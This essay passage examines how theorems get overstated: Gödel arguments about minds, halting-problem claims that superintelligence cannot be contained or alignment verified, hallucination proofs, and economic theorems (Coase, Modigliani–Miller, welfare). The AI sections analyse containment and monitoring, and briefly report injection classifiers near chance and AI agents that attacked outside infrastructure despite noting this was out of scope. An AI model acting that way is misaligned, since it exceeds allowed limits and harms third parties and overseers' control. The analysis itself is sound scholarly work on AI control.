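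Koellner grants the idealisation to see what follows from it. He assumes the ideal mind knows every truth of logic, draws every consequence of what it knows, knows only truths, and, whenever it knows something, knows that it does. Together with axioms for arithmetic and truth, these assumptions imply Gödel's disjunction. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson determined which stronger claims the assumptions leave open.

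| Claim about the ideal mind | Consistent with the assumptions? |
|---|---|
| It is equivalent to some machine | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| It knows that it is equivalent to some machine | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that it knows it is equivalent to | No (Reinhardt) |

Benacerraf's suggestion therefore remains possible even if the mind has these extraordinary powers. The assumptions favor Lucas, since the more the mind knows, the easier it should be to show that it surpasses every machine, but they are still not enough to prove that it does. A successful argument would need another premise, and Koellner finds it hard to see which one Lucas or Penrose had in mind.

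One candidate is that the ideal mind can always tell whether a system is consistent. Koellner shows how much this would assume by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, to the standard axioms of arithmetic. The enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so checking its consistency is as hard as settling the conjecture, which was still open when he wrote. Anyone who assumes at the outset that the mind can do this for every system is already assuming that it surpasses every machine.

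Popular accounts often leave out half of Gödel's conclusion. *The God of the Mathematicians*, an essay in the magazine First Things, reports that Gödel noted that his theorems imply machines "never will be able to think" and algorithms will never replace intuition. The essay omits the alternative, that some problems are unsolvable for us too. It also turns a claim about which sentences an ideal mind can prove into one about thinking in general.

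AI systems have recently proved major theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. These proofs count against the popular belief that Gödel's theorem prevents machines from solving deep mathematical problems. They do not refute Lucas, who expected machines to outdo people in many respects and claimed only that each machine would miss at least one truth that a mind could see.

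## Limits of computation cited as limits on AI

Lucas and Penrose used a limit on proof to argue that machines fall short of minds. Writers on AI safety more often cite limits on computation, usually to argue that nobody can verify or control advanced AI. Most of these arguments derive from Turing's 1936 theorem about whether a program will ever stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program halts on that input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists. For any proposed checker, we can write a contrary program that takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If the checker answers "yes", the contrary program loops forever.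 If the checker answers "no", it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker answered, so the checker is wrong.

The theorem is that every checker fails on some program, but a different checker may get that program right. A summary misstates the theorem if it reports that a single program defeats every checker, because for any single program and input, either a checker that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct, though we may not know which.

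The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A computer with M bits of memory and no new input has at most 2^M possible states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Its halting problem is therefore solvable in principle. This is little help in practice, because the number of possible states for a million bits has about 300,000 digits.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to any property of what a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. He proved that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses the example of adding 1 to a number. Given any program T and input I, one can write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then adds 1 to its own input. The new program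 adds 1 if and only if T halts on I, so a procedure that could tell whether any program adds 1 would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having at most 100 states, which can be checked by counting.

Now consider this program:

```
read a whole number n
print n + 1
```

The program "return n + 1" halts on every input and adds 1. Anyone can prove this by reading it, even though no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it adds 1.

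Programmers can also write programs that are easy to check. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program in it halts. A checker can also answer "don't know". Someone who runs only programs that a sound checker has proved safe will reject some harmless ones but never run a harmful one.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to automated content moderation, code review and the verification of aligned AI, and concludes that their guarantees "can never be total". That is right about a guarantee to judge every program correctly, but wrong about a guarantee for one program, because the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program behaves as required. The paper's suggested class exercise is more careful, asking students which claims about real systems would require deciding a property of behavior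 for arbitrary programs.

### The containment theorem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to the control of superintelligence. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and a controller that blocks the program only if it will. They then describe a program that runs another program T on input I, then calls an operation named HarmHumans. It harms someone if and only if T halts on I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Their theorem is that "the harming problem is undecidable". From this and a further assumption about superintelligent machines, they infer that the containment problem is incomputable.

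The claim became stronger in announcements and press coverage. The authors' institutions announced it under the headlines *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* (Max Planck Society) and *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (IMDEA Networks). The trade publication Process Online followed with *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable*.

| Place | Claim |
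|---|---|
| Theorem | No procedure decides, for every program and input, whether humans will come to harm |
| Authors' gloss on the corollary | No single algorithm solves every instance of the containment problem |
| Abstract | Total containment is impossible in principle |
| Title | Superintelligence cannot be contained |
| Max Planck Society | Controlling a super-intelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible" |
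| IMDEA Networks | Controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible |
| Process Online | Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable |

The Max Planck release also includes the accurate version, that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would produce harm, but it comes near the end. The paper's abstract also became stronger, with strict containment changing from "theoretically (and practically) infeasible" in the 2016 preprint to "impossible" in the journal.

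Part of the gap comes from how the paper defines "contained". A control strategy contains a machine only if it blocks the machine when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A superintelligence locked in a vault forever harms nobody, but it is not contained in this sense, because the vault also blocks harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues object that isolating an AI completely would forgo its benefits, which is a reasonable objection, but one about usefulness rather than computability.

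Applying a result about arbitrary programs to superintelligence requires an extra premise. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its programming language includes a harmful operation. These assumptions are not enough, because a machine could simulate any program and still contain no instruction that calls the harmful operation. Harm would then be easy to compute for that machine. The argument must also assume that the machine will act on the results of arbitrary programs, including by doing harm.

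The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made a similar point in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), arguing that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. It added that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER went too far in suggesting that only deliberately contrived programs are unpredictable in principle. A short, ordinary program can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and predicting whether the search will ever stop means settling Goldbach's conjecture. CSER also acknowledged that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

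Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, said in the press release that people would not know whether a containment algorithm was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. Operators could deal with this by keeping the AI switched off until the algorithm answers, and leaving it off if no answer comes within a week. The paper also infers that a checker will have, at best, a small but positive error rate. But a checker that may decline to answer can avoid errors altogether, although it will reject some harmless programs.

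One of the paper's own examples is the *busy beaver*, a machine that, among all simple machines with a given number of internal states, writes the most symbols before it stops. No procedure can identify the busy beavers for every number of states, but the paper correctly explains that this does not rule out an answer for any particular number. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. Researchers believed these machines would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

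Alfonseca told a reporter that the theorem will become "just a theoretical exercise" if human-level AI never arrives (Yuan 2021). But the arrival of such AI would not establish the missing premise, because that premise is about how people design the machine.

### Is alignment undecidable?

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) call an AI aligned if all its outputs pass a given test. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this for every AI. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved to be aligned. In one of their designs, a judge program examines each output and replaces any that fails the test with a dummy output that passes. If the model and the judge always halt, the combined system is aligned by construction. They say the main difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people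 want.

The title of the journal version by Melo and colleagues, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), makes the result sound more reassuring than it is. They had warned in their preprint that making alignment decidable does not solve it. Halting alone does not make alignment decidable either. For example, a program could take a number n, run some other program for n steps, and print "bad" if that program has stopped by then and "good" otherwise. It would halt on every input, but a procedure that could decide whether such programs ever print "bad" would solve the halting problem. The argument also needs a limit on input length, which Melo and colleagues assume in their main example. A checker can then try every input, although there are 2^1000 inputs of 1,000 bits.

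*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that checking one finite system does not show what it will become after it rewrites its own code. It argues that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

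That conclusion leaves out the words "for every". A delivery robot could rewrite its planning software every night and still send all its commands through a speed limiter that the software cannot alter. Its behaviour would keep changing, but its engineers could still prove that it would never command a speed above the limit. Gumbau Mezquita treats such protections as trade-offs that give up some generality, speed or exactness. They do have drawbacks, but a robot with a speed limiter need not be narrow in the ordinary sense.

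Unpredictability does not rule out every guarantee, because a system can be unpredictable in most respects and still provably obey a particular limit. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 paper, uses a common argument from Gödel's theorem and the halting problem to conclude that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, this makes "perfect guaranteed alignment impossible".

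The abstract of *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) states some conditions that the title leaves out. It claims that, under standard assumptions, formal certification is impossible over open-ended or unbounded sets of inputs. The claim still needs the words "for every system", because the two-line program accepts infinitely many inputs and has a certificate covering all of them.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) writes that alignment "is not solvable", but explains that the supporting theorems are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Großmann also writes that Alfonseca and colleagues showed it is undecidable "at runtime" whether an action will cause harm, but their theorem is about predicting harm before a program runs. In their model, all harm comes from one named operation, so a monitor could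 stop the program just before that operation. Monitoring real systems is hard for a different reason, which is that harmful actions are not identified in advance.

Großmann's practical evidence is more worrying than the theorems, and it matters whether or not the harming problem is decidable. In one study, classifiers meant to detect malicious instructions to AI agents did little better than chance against attacks that manipulated the context. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, AI agents attacked outside infrastructure even though one of them had written that this was beyond the intended scope.

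### The claim that human-like AI is intractable

A problem can be decidable but *intractable*, meaning that the resources needed to solve it grow too fast for large cases to be solved in practice. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades or so will be at best "decoys".

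The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw perfect examples from a distribution of situations and the ways people behave in them. Her task is to find a program of limited size that picks a suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. The proof shows that a fast method for doing this would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the solver receives examples and is promised that either some short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver must say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that this problem is intractable if standard but unproved assumptions in complexity theory hold.

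Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the gap and explains it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). The examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a fast program can generate, and the proof works only if Dr. Ingenia's method succeeds on all of these distributions, including ones unrelated to human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that every fast method fails on some distribution, but the paper containing it claims that every fast method fails on the human one.

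The proof uses no facts about people, so if the argument were sound, it would also show that nobody can train a program to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs learned to do that years ago. Guerzhoy adds an even simpler task, telling bright images from dark ones by average brightness.

Van Rooij and colleagues think their result is conservative because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very low target. Guerzhoy answers that they made her problem easier in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring success on arbitrary distributions. Restricting these to distributions that a fast program can generate does not make the problem much easier, because the "behaviour" can still be a cryptographic scrambling of the situation, which examples would not help anyone predict.

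The paper responds to the apparent success of existing AI by arguing that the resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing, and that current systems necessarily fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's target. But a method that fails on some distributions can succeed on others. The target is also extremely low, since a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question is far more likely than a random string of letters to be something a person might say. The theorem also does not give a size of situation at which learning becomes infeasible, because it concerns growth without limit.

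Even a repaired theorem would limit how well AI can imitate people, not what AI can do. AI systems have recently proved major theorems without having to reproduce the behaviour of human mathematicians.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, also challenges the broad claim that creating human-level systems is intractable. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced people who use language. If no physical process could feasibly produce such people, an exponentially unlikely event must have happened on Earth. The objection applies more to the wording of van Rooij and colleagues' abstract than to their formal problem, since evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable.

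### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that calibrated models will do this at a substantial rate when the facts follow no pattern, as with people's birthdays. The important hypothesis is that the model is calibrated.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) gives a version in which the model may answer "I don't know". A model is *calibrated* in the paper's sense if, for every threshold z between 0 and 1, it gives a probability above z to the same share of its own answers as of answers in real text.

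Suppose that in real text, the answer to a question about someone's birthday is the true date 80% of the time and "I don't know" 20% of the time. A model whose training data doesn't include Ann's birthday can be calibrated by answering "I don't know" 20% of the time and otherwise picking one of 365 dates at random. It will give a false date with probability 0.8 × 364/365, or about 80%. A model that always answers "I don't know" will never give a false date, but it is not calibrated, because it assigns that answer a probability of 1 when the answer appears only 20% of the time in real text.

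Under the theorem, the error rate across the whole set of such questions is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, because the number of facts seen once helps estimate how many are missing altogether. Any departure from calibration lowers this minimum by the same amount, so the minimum may be zero for a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer.

"Calibrated" ordinarily means something less demanding. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she says the chance is 70%, and she can decline to forecast and still be calibrated. The model in the example gives each possible birthday an accurate probability of about 0.2%, but it makes false statements because it names a date anyway.

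The hypothesis fits *base models*, which have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn from large amounts of text. Kalai and Vempala noted that later training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed table and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. They say hallucination persists partly because tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

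Another kind of proof uses diagonalization, as Turing did. For any model that always answers, it defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the model's output, so the model is always wrong. But these "facts" depend on the model, so the proof does not show that any model must be wrong about chemistry or birthdays. It also does not apply to a model that may abstain.

How often real models abstain has to be measured by experiment. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that an adjustment to ten open models made all of them less likely to commit wrongly to an answer. In one 4-billion-parameter model the rate of these errors fell from 38% to 15%, but in another of the same size it fell only from 43% to 41%. Abstaining when unsure will not prevent every false statement because, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a wrong answer need not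 be a guess. A model can confidently repeat a common misconception.

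## Three theorems of economics and their popular versions

Since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have been proving theorems about idealised agents and arguing about what they imply for policy. Three of these theorems have popular versions that leave out conditions: it makes no difference who holds a legal right, it makes no difference how a company raises its money, and free markets produce the best outcome. Ronald Coase and Merton Miller, whose names are on two of the theorems, later complained about how people had read them.

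### The Coase theorem

In "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960), Coase considered businesses that harm their neighbours. Suppose smoke from a factory does £100 of damage a day to the people living nearby, and a filter that stops the smoke costs £60 a day.

If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the factory can either buy their permission to pollute, which would cost at least £100 a day, or fit the filter for £60, so it fits the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the neighbours can offer it £80 a day to fit the filter, which leaves each side £20 better off than with the smoke. The factory fits the filter whoever holds the right, and the law affects only who pays for it.

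If people can bargain at no cost, know each other's costs and benefits, and can enforce clearly defined rights, they will agree on whatever arrangement maximises their combined wealth. Many statements of the theorem add that they will choose the same arrangement whoever holds the right. This also requires that the value people put on something doesn't depend on how rich they are. If the neighbours could raise only £40 a day, they could not pay for a filter, but if they held the right, they might refuse to sell it for less than £100.

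Bargaining is rarely free. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) notes that people who use a market have to discover prices, negotiate, draw up contracts, carry out inspections and settle disputes. Economists call the costs of doing this *transaction costs*. Suppose they come to £50 a day in the factory's case.

| Who holds the right | Bargaining is free | Bargaining costs £50 a day |
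|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Factory fits the filter | Factory fits the filter |
| Factory | Neighbours pay the factory to fit the filter | No agreement, and the smoke continues |

If the factory holds the right, an agreement would gain the two sides £40 a day in total, which is less than the £50 cost of negotiating, so the smoke continues. If the neighbours hold the right, the factory fits the filter without negotiating. With this negotiating cost, the law determines whether there is any smoke.

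This doesn't mean that victims should always hold the right. If the filter cost £140 a day, putting up with £100 of smoke damage would be cheapest. But if the neighbours held the right, the £50 would again prevent an agreement, and the factory would spend £140 to prevent £100 of damage. Coase concluded that the law should give rights to those who can use them most productively and make rights cheap to transfer.

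Hidden information can also prevent an agreement, even when bargaining is free. Suppose the factory has the right to pollute and can fit a filter for £60. Only the neighbours know whether the smoke costs them £70 or £100, and the two are equally likely. The factory names one price for fitting the filter. If it asks £70, the neighbours always accept and it earns £10. If it asks £100, they accept half the time, so it earns £20 on average. It therefore asks £100, and the neighbours refuse whenever the smoke costs them £70, even though the filter would cost £10 less than the harm it prevents.

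An economist could count hidden information as a transaction cost. But if every obstacle to agreement counts as one, the Coase theorem means little more than that people will reach any worthwhile agreement that nothing prevents. Defenders of coherence theorems face a similar choice when they decide what an agent's preferences can be about. In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) surveys decades of ambiguity and controversy over the Coase theorem and develops a version that is valid as a matter of economic logic.

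### Stigler's name and Coase's protest

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, named the Coase theorem. According to Econlib, he and his colleagues at first thought Coase had made an obvious mistake and invited him to dinner to discuss it. Stigler recalled that two hours of argument changed the vote from twenty to one against Coase to twenty-one to none in his favour. The version Stigler published in 1966 was that private and social costs are equal under perfect competition. It does not mention transaction costs because economists had already defined perfect competition as having none.

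Readers who missed this took the theorem to be about ordinary markets. A Cato Institute article discusses Stigler's version under the heading "The Non-Problem of Social Cost". In *Coase on Being Misunderstood*, the economist Rufus Pollock describes people in law and economics who seem fixated on the idea that bargaining will ensure an efficient outcome. He points out that the 1960 article discusses this idea only briefly, near the start, to introduce its main question of what to do when bargaining fails.

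Coase protested in 1988 that people often called the world of zero transaction costs "Coasian". He wrote that it was really the world of modern economic theory, "one which I was hoping to persuade economists to ...". His critics made the same mistake as his admirers. *The Real Coase Theorems* explains that many attacked him for neglecting transaction costs, when he had described a world without them to criticise the economic theory of the time.

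Coase was criticizing the view, associated with the economist Arthur Pigou, that governments usually have to tax or restrict harmful activities. He argued that the standard theory behind this view assumed zero transaction costs, and that if they were zero, the taxes would be unnecessary. This argument challenges the theory but leaves open what governments should do about smoke. In his Nobel lecture, Coase said that when transaction costs are positive, government action might do better than private negotiation, and that economists would have to study what real governments do to find out. He called the theorem "infamous" and a stepping stone, but he agreed with Stigler that one can question only its domain (the range of cases it covers), not its logic.

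### The Modigliani–Miller theorem

In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published a theorem about how companies raise money. A company can borrow, which commits it to paying interest, or it can sell shares, also called *equity*, whose owners receive whatever is left after the interest. They proved that, under certain conditions, the total value of a company's shares and debt does not depend on the mix of the two.

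Suppose a firm with no debt earns £100 million a year indefinitely, and investors require a 10% return for its level of risk. The firm is worth £1,000 million, since 10% of that is £100 million. If it borrows £500 million at 5% to buy back half of its shares, it pays £25 million a year in interest, which leaves £75 million for the remaining shareholders. Their shares are worth £500 million, so their return is 15%. The debt and the shares together are still worth £1,000 million.

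The shareholders' return has risen because they bear more risk. If earnings are equally likely to be £50 million or £150 million, shareholders in the debt-free firm get 5% or 15%, while those in the indebted firm get 5% or 25%. The range is twice as wide in the indebted firm.

Investors who can borrow on the same terms as the firm keep its total value fixed. Suppose the indebted firm's shares were priced at £550 million in total, while an identical debt-free firm was worth £1,000 million. Someone with a tenth of the indebted firm's shares could sell them for £55 million, borrow £50 million at 5%, and buy a tenth of the debt-free firm for £100 million, with £5 million left over. The new shares would yield £10 million a year, or £7.5 million after interest, the same income as before. Other investors would do the same until the two firms had the same total value.

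This argument assumes that there are no taxes, that trading is free and bankruptcy costs nothing, and that firms and investors borrow on equal terms and have the same information. It also assumes that the firm's earnings don't depend on its mix of debt and equity, so the theorem doesn't cover firms whose debt leads managers to work harder or take more risks.

Borrowing raises the firm's value if the government takes 25% of profits but lets firms deduct interest first. The debt-free firm now has £75 million a year after tax and is worth £750 million. If it borrows £500 million permanently, deducting the £25 million of annual interest saves it £6.25 million a year in tax. At 5%, that saving is worth £125 million, so the firm's total value rises to £875 million.

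The extra £125 million comes from the government. The firm's earnings before tax are unchanged, but investors receive more of them. The firm's owners are right to care about the mix, but society as a whole gains nothing from the borrowing.

### What Miller thought the theorem was for

According to the magazine CFO, the usual practical lesson of the Modigliani-Miller theorem is that companies should look for good investments first and worry about financing later. A stronger popular version is that financing is irrelevant. Miller rejected this in 1988, writing that the view that "nothing matters" in corporate finance was far from anything he and Modigliani had said about the real world. He admitted that their provocative presentation might have encouraged this view, and thought that perhaps they should have put more emphasis on the positive side of the result, that showing what doesn't matter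 can also show what does.

If financing does affect a firm's value, at least one of the theorem's hypotheses is false, and economists can check each of them. In the example above, the false hypothesis was the one about taxes. In *Why Financial Structure Matters*, Stiglitz (1988) found it ironic that a paper that seemed to make financial structure irrelevant had focused economists' attention on finance.

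In 1961, Miller and Modigliani published a companion theorem about dividends. The economist Douglas Diamond explains in *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (Chicago Booth Review, 2015) that the theorem holds the firm's investments fixed. A firm that pays a larger dividend then has to issue shares to raise the money, and its total value to shareholders stays the same. Diamond classes activists' campaigns for Apple and Microsoft to hand over their cash as disputes about investment, though some people treated them as disputes about dividends. A firm that keeps cash has chosen to invest in cash, so the theorem gives no reason to think the activists were wasting their time. Miller later studied cases where dividends might matter, including in a 1985 paper with Kevin Rock on what a dividend reveals about a firm's prospects.

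### The welfare theorems

Coase says a major task of economists since Adam Smith has been to formalise Smith's proposition that prices can coordinate an economy well without central planning. The two welfare theorems are the best-known product of that work. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved general versions of them in 1951.

In these theorems, a good result is a *Pareto efficient* one, meaning that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. This is a weak standard. If two people each want as much bread as possible, every way of sharing out 100 loaves between them is Pareto efficient, including 99 to 1.

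A market can produce such a division. Suppose Ann has 98 loaves and 100 bottles of wine, and Ben has 2 loaves and no wine. Each scores a bundle by multiplying the number of loaves by the number of bottles, and so spends half their wealth on bread and half on wine. Supply matches demand when one loaf trades for one bottle. Ben swaps one loaf for one bottle, which leaves him with 1 of each and Ann with 99 of each. Ann's score rises from 9,800 to 9,801 and Ben's from 0 to 1. No further change could help one of them without hurting the other.

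The first welfare theorem states that any competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. An equilibrium is a set of prices at which supply equals demand when everyone does as well as they can for themselves. The main conditions are:

- **Complete markets.** Everything anyone cares about has a price. This includes clean air, and also goods for delivery at each future date in each possible circumstance.
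- **Price-taking.** Nobody can influence prices by buying or selling more or less.
- **Wanting more.** However much people have, they would always like a little more of something.

The factory's smoke violates the first condition if there is no market in clean air. Ann could violate the second, since she is the only seller of wine. If she charged ten loaves a bottle, Ben would still spend one of his two loaves on wine and get a tenth of a bottle. Her score would rise to about 9,890. But the result would be inefficient, because both their scores would rise if Ben then gave her half a loaf for another two-fifths of a bottle.

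The second welfare theorem states that, conversely, any Pareto efficient outcome can be a competitive equilibrium if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. In the example, moving 48 loaves and 50 bottles from Ann to Ben gives each of them 50 of both. Like the first theorem, this one requires complete markets and price-taking. It also requires two other demanding conditions and some technical ones.

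One condition, *convexity*, requires that people like mixtures of two equally good bundles at least as much as either bundle, and that producing on a larger scale does not make each unit cheaper. Railways often don't meet the second requirement. Suppose a line costs £1,000 a day to keep open and £1 more for each passenger, and 200 people a day would each pay up to £10 to use it. Running the line is efficient because it creates £2,000 of value at a cost of £1,200, but no competitive price gives this result. At a fare of £1, the operator loses £1,000 a day, and at any higher fare, a price-taking operator with spare capacity would want to carry more than 200 passengers.

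The other condition is that the government can redistribute through *lump-sum transfers*, whose size does not depend on anything people do. Real taxes mostly depend on what people earn or spend. Without a tax, Ann will bake an extra loaf if she values the effort at six-tenths of a loaf. With a 50% tax, she would keep only half the loaf, so she won't bake it, even though it is worth more than her effort.

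A popular version of the first theorem is that economists have proved free markets produce the best outcome. This omits the theorem's conditions and gives "efficient" its everyday meaning, which few people would apply to Ben's one loaf. A subtler popular version of the second theorem is that governments should leave markets alone and deal with inequality afterwards through redistribution. That may be good advice in many cases, but the theorem supports it only for transfers that governments can hardly ever make.

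Arrow used the theorems much as Miller used his. In 1963 he compared medical care with the competitive ideal and traced many of its peculiarities to missing markets, since patients cannot buy insurance against every way a treatment might turn out. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz went further, showing that when information is imperfect or markets are incomplete, competitive outcomes are in general inefficient even by a standard that allows for those limits.

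Readers can also make the opposite error and treat a theorem's conditions as necessary. Coase credits economists with finding "the conditions necessary if Adam Smith's results are to be achieved", but the first theorem shows only that its conditions are sufficient. A monopolist who charged each customer the most that customer would pay would violate price-taking, yet the outcome would be efficient because everyone who valued the product above its cost would get it.

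### Pfleiderer's chameleons

*Chameleons* (Pfleiderer, 2020) gives a general account of how people come to ignore the conditions that an economic model's conclusions depend on. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, calls a model a *chameleon* if its assumptions have only a dubious connection with the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough scrutiny.

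*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reproduces a passage from Pfleiderer's 2014 draft that describes how a model's conclusion comes to be treated as a claim about the world. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model" to explore what follows from some assumptions. Other people report that "Q shows that X", as shorthand for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions". Some readers then take X as a plausible claim about the world. When a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic assumptions, so it is unfair to judge a model by them. They may add that X is an empirical matter and that everyone should take it seriously until tests reject it, which Pfleiderer describes as treating X as "innocent until proven guilty".

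The first reply is partly right. Defenders of a model can sometimes show that its conclusion still holds when they relax an unrealistic assumption, as Berresford did for unevenly spread birthdays. But the Modigliani–Miller conclusion does not hold under a 25% tax, which makes the indebted firm in the example a sixth more valuable than the debt-free one.

The second reply gives a model credit just for existing. Someone could build another model, with different assumptions, in which X is false. If we presume both models are sound until someone refutes them, we should take both X and its negation seriously, as we did before anyone built a model.

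### Bank capital

Pfleiderer has been on one side of a long dispute about how much equity banks should have to absorb losses. *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2024) compares two banks that each have $100 billion of assets and lose $4 billion. One has $97 billion in deposits and $3 billion in equity, so after the loss it owes more than it owns and is insolvent. The other has $85 billion in deposits and $15 billion in equity, so it has $11 billion of equity left. Internationally agreed rules let banks operate with equity of only 3% of total assets.

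In the Modigliani–Miller example, shareholders of the indebted firm required a 15% return only because the debt made their shares riskier. With less debt, each pound of equity carries less risk and needs a lower return. Banks often argue that equity is expensive because shareholders demand higher returns than depositors or other lenders. That argument is flawed as it stands, because one can't calculate the cost of adding equity by assuming that shareholders will still demand the same return.

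The banks' defenders reply that Modigliani and Miller's assumptions are unrealistic, especially for banks, and that arguments from corporate finance are therefore irrelevant. Admati and Hellwig agree about the assumptions, and write that the circumstances in which the mix of debt and equity makes no difference hardly ever occur. But they think the defenders are wrong to treat a conclusion as refuted because a theorem behind it does not apply. If the theorem fails for banks, the mix may affect a bank's costs, but that doesn't establish whether more equity would raise or lower them, or who would bear them.

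Admati and Hellwig answer those questions by looking at which conditions fail. Banks save tax by borrowing, and taxpayers make up the difference, as they did for the £125 million above. Governments also guarantee deposits, explicitly or implicitly, so banks can borrow at rates that don't reflect the risk of failure. Both make debt cheap for a bank's owners at other people's expense. The critics' first joint paper, in 2010, was subtitled "Why Bank Equity is Not Expensive". The later version, *Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2013), is subtitled "Why Bank Equity is Not Socially Expensive". The added word matters because the critics accept that equity can be expensive for bankers.

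*Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks* (DeAngelo and Stulz, 2013) makes the best theoretical case on the other side. Depositors value being able to withdraw money at any time and will accept lower interest in return. The paper shows that, under idealised conditions, a bank that provides this service should fund itself largely by debt, even without a tax advantage or guarantee. The title omits those conditions, though the abstract states them.

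Admati and Hellwig object that the model contains no uncertainty. If no loan can go bad, equity has no losses to absorb, so the bank unsurprisingly needs little of it. When loans can go bad, a bank with little equity endangers the service that is valued in the model, because worried depositors will demand more interest or withdraw their money.

That objection is convincing against anyone who uses the model to set rules for real banks, but it does not show how much equity banks should have. Admati and Hellwig claim that significantly more equity would bring large social benefits at virtually no social cost. This goes well beyond the points that funding costs depend on the whole mix of debt and equity and that private costs differ from social ones. It also depends on evidence about how banks and depositors would respond. The dispute continues in Washington, where regulators proposed lowering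 one of the requirements for large banks and, less than a year later, Admati, Pfleiderer and Seru (2026) commented on a new proposal.

### What market data can settle

The bridging premises of economic theorems are often false, but researchers can usually check them. According to Admati and Hellwig, studies of the 2007–2009 financial crisis found that banks with more equity relative to their total assets withstood losses better. Equity relative to *risk-weighted* assets, which counts supposedly safer assets for less, seemed to make no difference. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank turned out to have unacknowledged losses that came to more than 8% of its assets and exceeded its equity. Researchers can also compare firms under different tax systems, or see whether neighbours negotiate over pollution.

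There is no record of superintelligent systems to check in this way, so someone who applies a power-seeking theorem to one can't look up how often earlier ones resisted shutdown. Measurements of current AI models help, but using them to predict how much more capable models will behave requires the further premise that those models will resemble current ones in the relevant way. Mistakes may also be harder to correct. A legislature that gives the factory a right it shouldn't have can change the law the following year, but people who lost control of an AI system might not be able to regain it.

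In one respect AI researchers have better data than economists, who cannot rerun the 2008 financial crisis with better-funded banks. AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times, changing a single feature of its situation, and can train several versions with different rewards.

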